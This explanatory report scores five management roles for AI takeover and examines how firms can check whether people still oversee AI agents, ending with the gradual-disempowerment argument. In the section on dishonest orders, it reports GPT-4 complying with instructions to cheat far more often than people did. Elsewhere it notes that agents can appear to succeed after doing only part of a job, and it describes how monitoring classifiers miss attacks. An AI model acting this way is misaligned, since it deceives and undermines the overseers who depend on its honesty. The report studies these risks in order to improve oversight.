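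### The scoring method

Each role gets a score from 0 to 4 on five criteria, and a higher score means the role is easier to hand over.

| Criterion | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours: how much of the role's time goes on work that agents can do | Hardly any | About half | Nearly all |
| Records: how far the work being managed leaves digital records | Hardly at all | Partly | Almost completely |
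| Errors: how cheap and reversible mistakes are | Serious mistakes do great and lasting harm | Some are costly, but most are fixable | Cheap, and fixable within a day |
| Law and consent: how little they require a person | A person must make most decisions | A person must make some decisions | No decision requires a person |
| AI subordinates: how many of those supervised are AI agents | None | About half | Nearly all |

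The fifth criterion is there because a manager of AI agents doesn't have to coach them, persuade them to work on a Saturday or follow employment law when switching one off, and these tasks are some of the hardest parts of management to automate.

The scores below are judgements based on the tests, laws and workplaces already described, and another person could reasonably set any of them a point higher or lower. They apply to large organisations in the European Union in December 2026. Some of the scores for law and consent would be higher in most of the United States.

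### Scoring the five roles

A dispatcher or shift scheduler decides which driver takes which job, or who works when.

- Hours: 3. Forecasting demand, filling shifts and approving swaps take up most of the week. Agents are less suited to hearing complaints about an unfair rota.
- Records: 4. Orders, vehicle positions and clock-in times are all digital.
- Errors: 3. A bad swap usually means an afternoon of long queues.
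- Law and consent: 3. The law rarely requires a person to make a single assignment, but in Germany, for example, an employer with a works council needs its agreement on working hours.
- AI subordinates: 0. The drivers and shop staff are people.

A software project coordinator keeps track of a team's tasks and deadlines but does not hire or appraise anyone.

- Hours: 2. Agents can write briefs, chase updates and revise the plan. In tests they were unreliable at choosing a direction and bad at stopping when they should.
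- Records: 4. The code, the task list and most of the discussion are on the firm's systems.
- Errors: 3. The coordinator can reassign a task the next day, and the team can usually withdraw a faulty release, though a missed launch costs more.
- Law and consent: 3. No law reserves the job for a person, but the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of software that evaluates staff or assigns tasks according to their behaviour.
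- AI subordinates: 3. This assumes a team in which agents write most of the code.

The contact-centre team leader is the one from the earlier examples.

- Hours: 2. AI saved 44% of her week in the worked example, though that rested on an invented figure.
- Records: 4. Software can record and transcribe every call.
- Errors: 2. A wrong refund is cheap, poor coaching does slow damage, and a wrongful dismissal is expensive.
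- Law and consent: 2. A person must usually decide on dismissals, but not on shift swaps or reports.
- AI subordinates: 2. This assumes that AI handles about half of the calls.

A hospital ward manager is a senior nurse who runs a ward and its staff.

- Hours: 1. AI can draft the rota, the supply orders and the reports. Much of the remaining work is with nurses, patients and families in person.
- Records: 2. Electronic charts show which medicines a patient received, but not that a new nurse is too frightened to ask for help.
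- Errors: 1. Ordering too many gloves does no harm, but a night with too few nurses could cost a life.
- Law and consent: 1. Hospital rules commonly require a qualified nurse to be in charge of patients' care. Patients may also object to anything else. Peking University reports a talk in which the investor Kai-Fu Lee named nursing among the jobs that depend on a trust people will never place in machines.
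- AI subordinates: 0. The nurses are people.

A division head runs part of a large firm, with a separate budget and several managers.

- Hours: 1. AI can prepare forecasts and budget figures, but negotiating, persuading and settling disputes probably take up most of the week.
- Records: 2. Sales and costs are digital. The reason two managers distrust each other is not.
- Errors: 0. Closing a factory is expensive and hard to reverse, and the firm cannot try it out cheaply first.
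- Law and consent: 2. Division heads are often not directors, so company law seldom requires a person. Dismissals still do, and boards and large customers generally want someone who can speak for the firm.
- AI subordinates: 1. The direct reports are human managers, with perhaps a few agents that work for the division head.

| Role | Hours | Records | Errors | Law and consent | AI subordinates | Total | Lowest of all five | Lowest of the first four |
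|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software project coordinator | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Dispatcher or shift scheduler | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Contact-centre team leader | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Division head | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital ward manager | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

### Why the two orders differ

The coordinator ranks first by total score, followed by the dispatcher, the team leader, the division head and the ward manager. If each role is ranked by the lowest of its five scores instead, the coordinator and the team leader tie for first and the other three tie for last.

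That puts the dispatcher level with the division head, which can't be right, because ride-hailing software already assigns trips to human drivers without anyone approving them. Having no AI subordinates makes a role harder to hand over but doesn't prevent it, whereas a very low score on any of the other criteria might. Applying the lowest-score rule only to the first four criteria therefore makes more sense. This ranks the dispatcher first, the coordinator and the team leader joint second, the ward manager fourth and the division head last.

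This order still differs from the order by total at the top and the bottom. The coordinator has the highest total only because of its three points for AI subordinates. Without that criterion, the dispatcher would lead by 13 to 12. At the bottom, the division head has a higher total than the ward manager because its other scores make up for its 0 for errors, which they can't do under the lowest-score rule.

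The lowest-score rule is based on what economists call the O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If one part of a job still needs a person, the job survives even when AI does everything else well. The total score seems a better guide to how much of a role will change soon, but the lowest score seems better for judging whether the firm can do without a person in it. Taking over a role means doing without that person, so the lowest score matters more here, and it makes the dispatcher the best candidate to go first.

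### Which single scores would change the order

| Changed score | When it would apply | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher, AI subordinates: 0 to 4 | The vehicles are driverless taxis | Total of 17, ahead of the coordinator |
| Dispatcher, errors: 3 to 0 | The vehicles are ambulances | Total of 10, behind the team leader, and joint last by lowest score |
| Coordinator, AI subordinates: 3 to 0 | Developers write the code themselves | Total of 12, behind the dispatcher |
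| Coordinator, hours: 2 to 3 | Agents get better at dropping failing projects | Lowest score of 3, level with the dispatcher |
| Team leader, AI subordinates: 2 to 4 | AI handles nearly every call | Total of 14, ahead of the dispatcher |
| Ward manager, law and consent: 1 to 3 | Hospitals no longer need a nurse in charge | Total of 7, ahead of the division head |

The order within the top three roles is fragile, as is the order of the bottom two, but the gap between the two groups is more secure. When roles are ranked by total score, no change to a single score would move a role from one group to the other.

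The team leader has a 2 on three of the first four criteria, so better AI alone would not raise the role's lowest score. Mistakes would also have to become less harmful and the rules on dismissal looser. The coordinator is limited only by the score for hours, so that role's ranking is the most likely to change if agents improve quickly.

### How far AI could go in each role

Dispatching could reach step 4, where the AI decides alone, before any other role. Ride-hailing dispatch is already at that step for single trips. A weekly rota would more naturally stop at step 3, because staff need notice of their shifts, which gives a manager time to object.

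The coordinator's role could reach step 3 first, with the agent assigning tasks unless someone steps in. The team leader's role could reach step 2, where the AI recommends whom to coach and on what, although swaps and small refunds could move beyond that step. The ward manager's role could also reach step 2, with a nurse signing or changing each draft rota.

Step 1 seems to be the safe limit for a division head's large decisions, because AI models are unreliable at choosing between plans before the results are in. A chief executive can already ask a chatbot for a strategy, but anyone who can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one may give up real authority without getting better decisions.

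### Do middle managers or front-line supervisors go first?

Many people expect AI to take over middle managers' roles first because so much of their work is relaying information. Deloitte's *The work chart vs. org chart* argues that each layer of management exists because people were once the most reliable way to gather, interpret and pass on information. Deloitte expects the "relay" layers in the middle to shrink as AI does more of this work.

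Deloitte's main example is a finance team that closes the accounts every month. After a redesign, the time the manager spends pulling the results together falls from about two days to less than half a day, and the number of hand-offs falls from five to one. The figures are illustrative, and Deloitte sells advice on this kind of reorganisation. Nobody in the example loses their job, so it is better evidence that managers could spend less time on this work than that their jobs could disappear.

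Deloitte's view of which work is easiest to hand to AI mostly agrees with the ranking. It favours work where the risks are low, people can reverse mistakes and software can monitor quality, such as project offices and customer operations. It expects more difficulty where the law requires duties to be kept separate or where safety is at stake, as on a hospital ward.

However, managers at any level may relay information. The software coordinator supervises no managers but may do more relaying than anyone else in the ranking. A middle manager who spends the week settling disputes between departments does much less. The argument therefore applies to people at any level whose work is mostly relaying information.

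Liu argues in *Could AI wipe out middle management?* that AI makes a real difference only when it tackles the weakest link in a problem, which in companies could be middle management. If so, firms have a strong reason to want to replace middle managers, but this is not evidence that AI can do their work.

The ranking only partly supports the rival view that AI could take over front-line supervisors' roles first because firms already measure the work they oversee. The best evidence for that view is the spread of algorithmic management in warehouses and ride-hailing. Dispatchers and contact-centre leaders do rank early. Ward managers also supervise front-line staff, but they rank later because a shortage of nurses is dangerous even though hospitals measure much of what happens on a ward.

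The two views can also both be right, depending on whether we measure the number of posts lost or the share. When every manager's span widens equally, as in the earlier example, middle managers lose a larger share of their posts, but front-line supervisors lose more posts in total.

### Do AI agents create work for managers?

Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, accepts much of the argument about relaying information but thinks agents also create new work for managers. In *AI agents need middle managers too*, an October article for the Financial Times, Lee (2026) argues that roles built around moving and reconciling a company's information must change once that work becomes very cheap.

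An earlier article by Lee in the People's Daily, *靠什么赢在AI时代* (李, 2026), describes a role that middle managers could move into. A "directly responsible individual" is responsible for a business result, works across departments and directs a large number of AI workers. In a start-up, 70% to 80% of the core team might have this role, with no unnecessary middle layer. Lee advises large traditional companies to move more slowly and start by converting their best middle managers.

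Lee argues that people should stay in these posts because AI cannot be held accountable. In *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*, Ganglani (2026) reports that Lee thinks every consequential task given to AI needs a person who answers for it to the board and shareholders. Lee expects this to become the most important kind of job in a company.

Directing agents could still be a rare job. If a firm with 50 middle managers needs only ten people to direct its agents, Lee would be right about the new work, but 40 managers would still lose their jobs. The accountability argument is also weaker for routine decisions, where compensation is usually enough.

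Some of the new work may be temporary. The Economist's *Bonfire of the middle managers* suggests that AI may benefit middle managers for now. It cites Raffaella Sadun of Harvard Business School, who notes that effective middle managers get more staff to take up training, including at companies trying to persuade people to use AI. Demand for this help should fall once most staff have learned to use the tools.

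The fifth criterion treats AI subordinates as a reason why a firm could do without a human manager, whereas Lee treats them as a reason to have one. If we reverse the scores on that criterion, so that 0 becomes 4 and 3 becomes 1, the totals are 17 for the dispatcher, 13 for the coordinator, 12 for the team leader, 9 for the ward manager and 8 for the division head. The dispatcher then ranks first by total as well as by lowest score.

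Who is right probably depends on how well agents can manage each other. Recent models can delegate to one helper but are much worse at organising large groups, so for now a firm that runs thousands of agents has more reason than a small software team to follow Lee's advice.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect only a small fall in the number of managers. The table shows their median forecasts from Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, as of 5 December 2026, for the change in US employment since 2025. The last column gives the range with a 50% chance of containing the result, according to the combined forecast.

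| Occupation | By 2030 | By 2035 | Middle half of the forecast for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General managers | −3.2% | −4.6% | −18.0% to +8.0% |
| Software developers | −6.7% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |
| Registered nurses | +7.7% | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% |
| All occupations | −0.9% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% |

Of the five roles, the division head is closest to a general manager. On the median forecasts, general managers' share of all jobs would fall by about 2.4% by 2035, for instance from 2.5% to 2.44%. The forecast range includes both a loss of more than a sixth of these jobs and a modest increase.

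The professional forecasters quoted in Metaculus' *General Managers* disagree about the reasons. Yann Riviere thinks that the role is particularly at risk because so much of it could be automated, but that managers may at first keep their jobs by replacing the people under them. Nathan Metzger expects human managers to remain even in firms with no other human employees, unless AI automates all labour or demand shifts away from the businesses that employ them. Jared Leibowich, like Lee, thinks many managers will switch to managing agents and giving final approval where liability is high.

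Another forecaster on Metaculus applies the O-ring argument to jobs in general. This forecaster expects many jobs to be protected until 2030 because part of the work will still need a human, but expects AI to be good enough by 2035 to outweigh that protection. If so, the lowest-score rule is a better guide to the next few years than to the 2030s.

Official projections are more optimistic. Singulariki's *Job outlook*, an unofficial copy of the US government's projections for 2024 to 2034, shows employment growing by 4.4% for general and operations managers and by 23.2% for medical and health services managers, the group closest to ward managers. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that the newer projections, for 2025 to 2035, again place health services managers among the occupations adding the most jobs.

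Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which makes the official projections, says it assumes that technology will advance at about its past pace. Metaculus treats the official projection of about 3% total employment growth over the decade as a rough guide to what would happen with little or no AI. Someone who expects agents to improve quickly therefore has reason to give the official figure for general managers less weight than the forecasters' figure.

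In August the Bureau also sorted 831 occupations into four groups by their exposure to AI. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines three measures of what AI could do with two of what people use it for. The highest group contains 206 occupations, including customer service representatives and web developers, according to TechInformed. Contact-centre leaders and software coordinators manage people in these two occupations, so both roles could shrink along with their teams.

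The Bureau warns that its groups do not predict job losses. Its three theoretical measures assume AI no better than that of mid-2023. All five sources treat the parts of a job as independent, which ignores bottlenecks, so the exposure ranking is closer to adding up the scores than to finding the lowest one.

These figures can't be used to test the order of the five roles directly, because they measure the number of jobs, not who makes the decisions. A hospital could hire more ward managers for new wards even after software had taken over all the rotas. Narrower forecasting questions would help, such as when half of large contact centres will let software approve shift swaps without a manager, or when a large hospital will first publish a ward's rota without a nurse's signature.

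## Checking whether people still oversee the firm

A nurse who still signs every ward rota has formal authority over it, but if she signs whatever appears on the screen, the software has real authority. A firm can check for this by counting how often people overrule the AI, planting errors to see how many they catch, timing their decisions, and asking them to run the process without the AI. Any of these checks can mislead if the firm relies on it alone.

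### How often people overrule the AI

The approval rate is the easiest number to collect, because most systems log every approval. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many users click without reading, but most requests are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, although some rejections may only be requests for small changes.

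Suppose an agent makes 600 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong. A perfect reviewer would overrule the six mistakes. A reviewer who overruled six decisions at random would have the same override rate, but would catch a mistake only about once every 17 days and overrule nearly six correct decisions a day.

Many real overrides resemble the random ones. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation when making bail decisions. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) found that managers' overrides significantly reduced profitability at a car-parts retailer. Frequent overrides are therefore decent evidence that people control the decisions, but they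 do little to show that this control improves results.

The firm can get a more informative count if the manager records her own choice before she sees the AI's. It can then count how often she abandons a correct choice for a wrong recommendation, a measure that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes in a study of pathology. Because she has to make each of these decisions herself, a firm could probably do this only for a sample.

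### How many planted errors they catch

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request, using 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. An AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

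The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for using the classifier by default. An engineer protecting her own company's database would probably catch more than 13.6%. The fall in the catch rate during a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, because testers who saw the command late had as much at stake as those who saw it early.

Planted errors can also make oversight look better than it is. If a firm plants 30 errors a day among the 600 decisions, the manager sees an error about once in 17 decisions instead of once in 100, which may keep her more alert than usual. Small tests are also imprecise, since a manager who catches seven out of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A manager who rejects everything catches every planted error, so the firm must also count the good decisions she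 rejects.

A firm could also test whether people notice what the AI has left out, which planting errors in its recommendations doesn't do. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) gives the example of a recruiter who approves a shortlist after AI has filtered and ranked the candidates. In that case, the firm could remove a strong candidate from the list and check whether the recruiter notices.

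### How long they spend on each decision

Reviewing 600 decisions a day at two minutes each takes 20 hours, the work of two and a half full-time people. If one manager signs them all in an eight-hour day, she has 48 seconds for each. A firm can therefore sometimes tell from its staffing alone that decisions aren't being reviewed carefully.

Firms usually compromise by checking a random sample of decisions. The table shows what a firm gets for the time it spends checking if six of the day's 600 decisions are wrong.

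| Share reviewed | Hours a day | Errors in the sample, on average | Chance that it contains no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 6 | 0% |
| Half | 10 | 3 | 2% |
| 10% | 2 | 0.6 | 53% |
| 5% | 1 | 0.3 | 73% |

Checking 10% of a day's 600 decisions takes two hours, and on more than half of all days the reviewer will see no errors, however careful she is. Still, if she checked that tenth perfectly, she would find an average of 0.6 errors a day, nearly as many as the roughly 0.8 she would find by reading all 600 and catching errors at the testers' rate of 13.6%.

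Samples are better for measuring errors than for fixing them. Over 20 working days, the 10% sample would contain about 12 errors, enough to roughly estimate the error rate, but about 108 others would go through unchecked.

Time records can mislead in both directions. An expert may recognise a bad rota in ten seconds, and a slow approval may mean that someone left the page open during lunch. The design of the approval form can also influence what a manager decides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If approving takes one click and overruling requires a written explanation, a busy manager has a reason to approve.

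Better AI makes one part of the problem worse, because reviewers find errors less often. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each decision finds about one error every 3.3 hours if 1% of decisions are wrong, and one every 33 hours if 0.1% are. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that motivating people to check AI becomes harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. A firm might reasonably accept the rare failures instead of paying for careful checking, but it should not then count the reviewer as a safeguard.

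### Whether they could run the process without it

People who can no longer do a job may find it hard to judge whether AI has done it well. They also can't switch the AI off without stopping the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI wears down the skills that oversight requires. *The oversight paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) adds that better AI could weaken oversight, because reviewers have less first-hand knowledge of the work as the AI does more of it.

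A firm can test whether people still oversee it by turning the AI agent off for a day. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* suggests removing access to AI from time to time to keep people's skills sharp, so the test might also help with that.

To take over from the AI, a firm needs enough skilled people. Suppose each of the 600 daily decisions takes six minutes to make from scratch. Together they would take 60 hours a day, or the work of seven and a half full-time people. Two managers kept on to review the AI's work could not make them all, however good they were.

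A team might pass a drill only because it fell on a quiet day, or because one experienced manager who is about to retire did most of the work. Failing a drill is not always alarming either. Few large firms could run their payroll by hand, but nobody thinks that payroll software controls those firms. Drills matter more for decisions that involve judgment, such as whom to promote, because people who get out of practice may also lose their sense of what a good decision looks like.

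### When people defer to AI

Several large experiments suggest that people often follow automated advice when they shouldn't. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose which job applicants to interview. They chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI or an AI that showed no racial preference. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Under some conditions, the AI's bias affected even people who thought its recommendations were poor.

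Professionals can be just as easily influenced. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between applicants for jobs or loans. Some had help from a model that took gender and nationality into account. The researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as others followed a model designed to be fair.

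In follow-up interviews and workshops with a small group, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A manager may therefore notice that a decision is unfair and approve it anyway, and her approval looks the same in the firm's records as one from a manager who didn't notice.

Other evidence suggests that deference to AI depends on the reviewer and the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, in nine studies but not in four others. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their work, while many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the result. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed incorrect AI advice 3.9%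 of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public. The experiments with the highest rates of deference therefore probably overstate how often experienced managers defer when reviewing their own team's work.

What a firm calls its AI may also affect how well managers check its work. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) describes an experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at Boston Consulting Group. Managers had 20 minutes to review five documents with built-in errors. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had produced the documents, and others that an "AI employee" who reported to them had. The label made little difference to most managers. But among the 23% whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, those who heard "AI employee" caught about 16% fewer errors and were more likely to ask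 someone else to check the work. In this group, requests for a second review went together with less careful checking, so a firm that counts such requests could mistake them for caution. The result comes from a subgroup, so it needs repeating before firms rely on it.

Firms can make overseers less likely to defer to the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling overseers clearly that they may override it, training them on cases where it is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it does not harm their careers. It is hard to protect their careers in this way if they are also held to a target for decisions per hour.

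### How approval habits change

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.)

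Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is partly expected, because someone who approves every step can refuse one instead of interrupting. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from the others at the start. An interruption also doesn't always mean that someone caught a mistake. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give Claude missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming.

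In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. On the four-step scale, this moves many small decisions from step 2 to step 3, except that the veto now belongs mainly to software. Users can change the setting back, but most no longer have to decide how much freedom to give the agent.

### Who would refuse a dishonest order?

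Managers oversee the people and agents below them. They are also a check on executives, because an executive's order has no effect until somebody carries it out.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how honestly people behave when they delegate a task to a machine. In the first, 597 people reported the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it.

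| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose the examples the machine learned from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave similar results among those who did. The likely explanation is that the dial let people profit from a lie without having to ask for one. Similarly, a director who tells an agent to get labour costs below 12% of sales could benefit if the agent trims staff's recorded hours, without having told it to do so.

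Directors also give human managers vague goals, and the experiments did not test whether people cheat as much when they give such a goal to a person. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked AI to cheat about as often as they asked people to in the die-roll game, and only slightly more often in a game about paying tax.

The difference was much larger among those who received the instructions. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that when told to cheat as much as possible in the die-roll game, people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In the tax game, people complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 61%. People refused even though they could earn a bonus by complying.

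If a dishonest order had to pass through three managers who each independently complied 42% of the time, it would get through 7% of the time. With three agents that each complied 93% of the time, it would get through 80% of the time. Real managers are less of an obstacle than this calculation implies, because they could lose their salaries and executives can promote the obedient ones. The models are also old (the others were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced cheating the most, but in a firm the person who wants the cheating may also write the instructions.

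### What else is lost when managers go

Managers can refuse to take part in wrongdoing or report it to someone who can stop it. At WorldCom, an American telecoms company that went bankrupt in 2002, two accounting managers objected to making false entries and considered resigning, but they made the entries. Internal auditors led by Cynthia Cooper later uncovered $3.8 billion of false entries and reported them to the board's audit committee. A firm that cuts its internal auditors along with its middle managers, as Cloudflare did this year, may lose both checks.

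Managers can also tell the people at the top what the records omit. A contact centre's team leader may know that calls are getting shorter because handlers have started cutting off difficult callers, while the figures might make the handlers look more efficient.

One could argue that agents would make oversight easier, because software keeps fuller records than managers do and managers hide bad news, especially when it reflects badly on them. If each of four layers of management passes on 80% of the bad news it receives, only 41% reaches the top. An agent that reports directly to the chief executive avoids those losses. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

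This reply is strong for anything a firm records, but records help only if someone with a reason to look for problems reads them. WorldCom's false entries, for example, were in its books the whole time. The executives with the most to fear from an agent's logs may also control who can see them, so a firm with few managers would need to give access to people outside those executives' chain of command, such as the board's audit committee. Staff would still need a person they could talk to about things nobody records. An agent could ask them what is going wrong, but they might not be frank if they thought their answers would affect their ratings.

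### When AI checks AI

Since people are poor at checking hundreds of small actions, firms will probably have AI do more of this checking. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those it missed. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. People seem more useful for reviewing whole plans, which they reject far more often than small actions. Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

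An AI checker can share the weaknesses of the agent it checks, as Seymour Cash did at Anthropic's shop. Two checkers can also share weaknesses with each other. If each misses 10% of errors, together they miss 1% when their mistakes are independent, but 10% when they miss the same errors. A firm therefore can't work out how safe a chain of AI checkers is from each checker's miss rate alone.

People can oversee such a system by testing the checker instead of repeating its work. Planting errors is a good way to do this because the classifier's detection rate, unlike the testers', did not fall over a long session. Outsiders can also help. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier and recommended improvements, the share of Apollo's simulated attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. The tests should also include work that looks finished but isn't, since Data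 & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that agents can appear to succeed after doing only part of a job.

Someone must also decide what the checker looks for. Anthropic built its classifier to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. A similar checker in a shop might stop an agent from deleting staff records but let it give the same person every Saturday night shift.

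## Whether AI management adds to gradual disempowerment

If managers at one firm approve whatever their software proposes, most of the harm falls on that firm, its staff and its customers. But people in general could lose influence over what the economy produces and for whom if managers at most firms do the same. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control of the economy, culture and the state in this way, without any AI system trying to seize power.

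### The argument step by step

The argument for gradual disempowerment begins with two reasons why large institutions serve people as well as they do. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people's work and cooperation. A government that lives on taxes from productive citizens has a reason to pay for schools, and even a dictatorship needs guards who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues think we tend to overlook the second reason because no society has ever been without it. Their closest example of such a society is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income, so it needs less from its citizens and tends to answer to them less. Norway is an exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

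If firms and governments could use AI for most work, they would need people less, and people would lose some of their means of steering them. A strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and people without wages have less to spend. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so this would be a large change.

Competition rewards firms that hand the most management to AI. A firm that insists on human approval may be slower or more expensive than its rivals, and investors may prefer firms that can grow by copying software. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes AI more likely to take them. Each decision looks reasonable to the person making it. A retailer saves money by having AI plan its rotas, a graduate avoids a career in shop management, and a minister who wants growth decides against a new regulation.

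Kulveit and colleagues doubt that we can rely on the state to correct the economy, or on voters to correct the state. They argue that firms that profit from AI can spend some of the money on lobbying. If the state instead redistributes the profits, people become dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment means that people control a shrinking share of resources and decisions, even if they are richer than ever. Absolute disempowerment means that they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

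A fall in people's share of income can lead to a fall in what they can buy. Suppose people receive all the income in an economy that then grows tenfold, while their income doubles. Their share falls to 20%, though they can still buy twice as much of anything whose price has not changed. But if demand from AI firms makes electricity five times as expensive, their entire income would buy only 40% as much electricity as it would have before.

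Evidence about managers almost entirely concerns relative disempowerment. A firm that uses software to draw up its budget can still pay good wages and sell cheap food. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. On that view, people keep control if they still get the outcomes they want and can change those outcomes when they want something else.

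### What managers add to the argument

Replacing workers with AI mainly removes their bargaining power. If AI answers a contact centre's calls, the 120 handlers can no longer win better shifts by threatening to leave. When AI replaces managers, it also takes over decisions about goals, budgets and hiring.

The usual economic statistics would mostly not show this second change. In the earlier example of a firm with 4,096 workers and 585 managers, the managers are an eighth of the staff but decide most of what the others do. If AI took over all their decisions, people would lose much more control over the firm than if AI replaced the workers, but employment and wages would fall far less.

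Human managers also act on preferences that are not part of the firm's objectives. One might keep a slow but kind employee, and another might refuse to open the shop on Christmas Day. Some of these preferences are bad, such as favouritism, but together they make firms behave somewhat more like the people who work in them.

Managers could lose this influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will first have to compete with teams of people and AI, and only later with AI alone. These mixed teams could outcompete people without AI because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. A firm might therefore keep as many managers as before but make decisions that few of them would have made themselves.

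### From the rota to the strategy

Delegating one decision can make it easier to delegate the next. Software that writes the rotas has the best forecast of how many staff each shop needs, so the firm may have it propose the staffing budget too. If it sets that budget, it also has the information to judge which vacancies are worth filling. Eventually it has the costs and sales of every shop and can recommend which ones to close.

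| Decision handed to AI | What people still decide | What could stop the path here |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly rotas | Each shop's staffing budget | Staff or a works council object |
| Each shop's staffing budget | Whom to hire and dismiss | The firm sets fixed limits that only a person can change |
| Hiring and dismissal | How to divide money between shops | The law requires a person to decide |
| Dividing money between shops | Which businesses to be in | The board must approve large changes |
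| Which businesses to be in | The goal the AI pursues | AI chooses badly between plans, or directors refuse to give up the decision |

Most firms that use such software are in or near the first row of the table, but firms don't have to move down it in order. Andon Labs let its agent Luna interview shop staff from the start. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) attributes the shop's first dismissal to Claude, the model behind Luna, although people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Whether that description is fair depends on how willing they were to reject the recommendation.

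PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that the start-up Skyfall AI intends to buy a business and have an AI run it, with the goal of doubling its revenue. As of July this was only a plan, and people chose the goal. But a company that begins with an AI chief executive would have passed most of the stopping points in the table on its first day.

Competitive pressure is much stronger for the first rows than for the last. Suppose a retailer with sales of $1 billion makes a profit of 3% and spends 1.2% of sales on managers' pay. If AI let it halve that pay, its profit would rise by a fifth, which would put pressure on its rivals to do the same. If its directors spent 200 hours a year, at $500 an hour, examining the AI's largest proposals, that would cost $100,000, or 0.01% of sales, which is too little to drive a firm out of business. Human approval of rare, large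 decisions could therefore survive strong competition.

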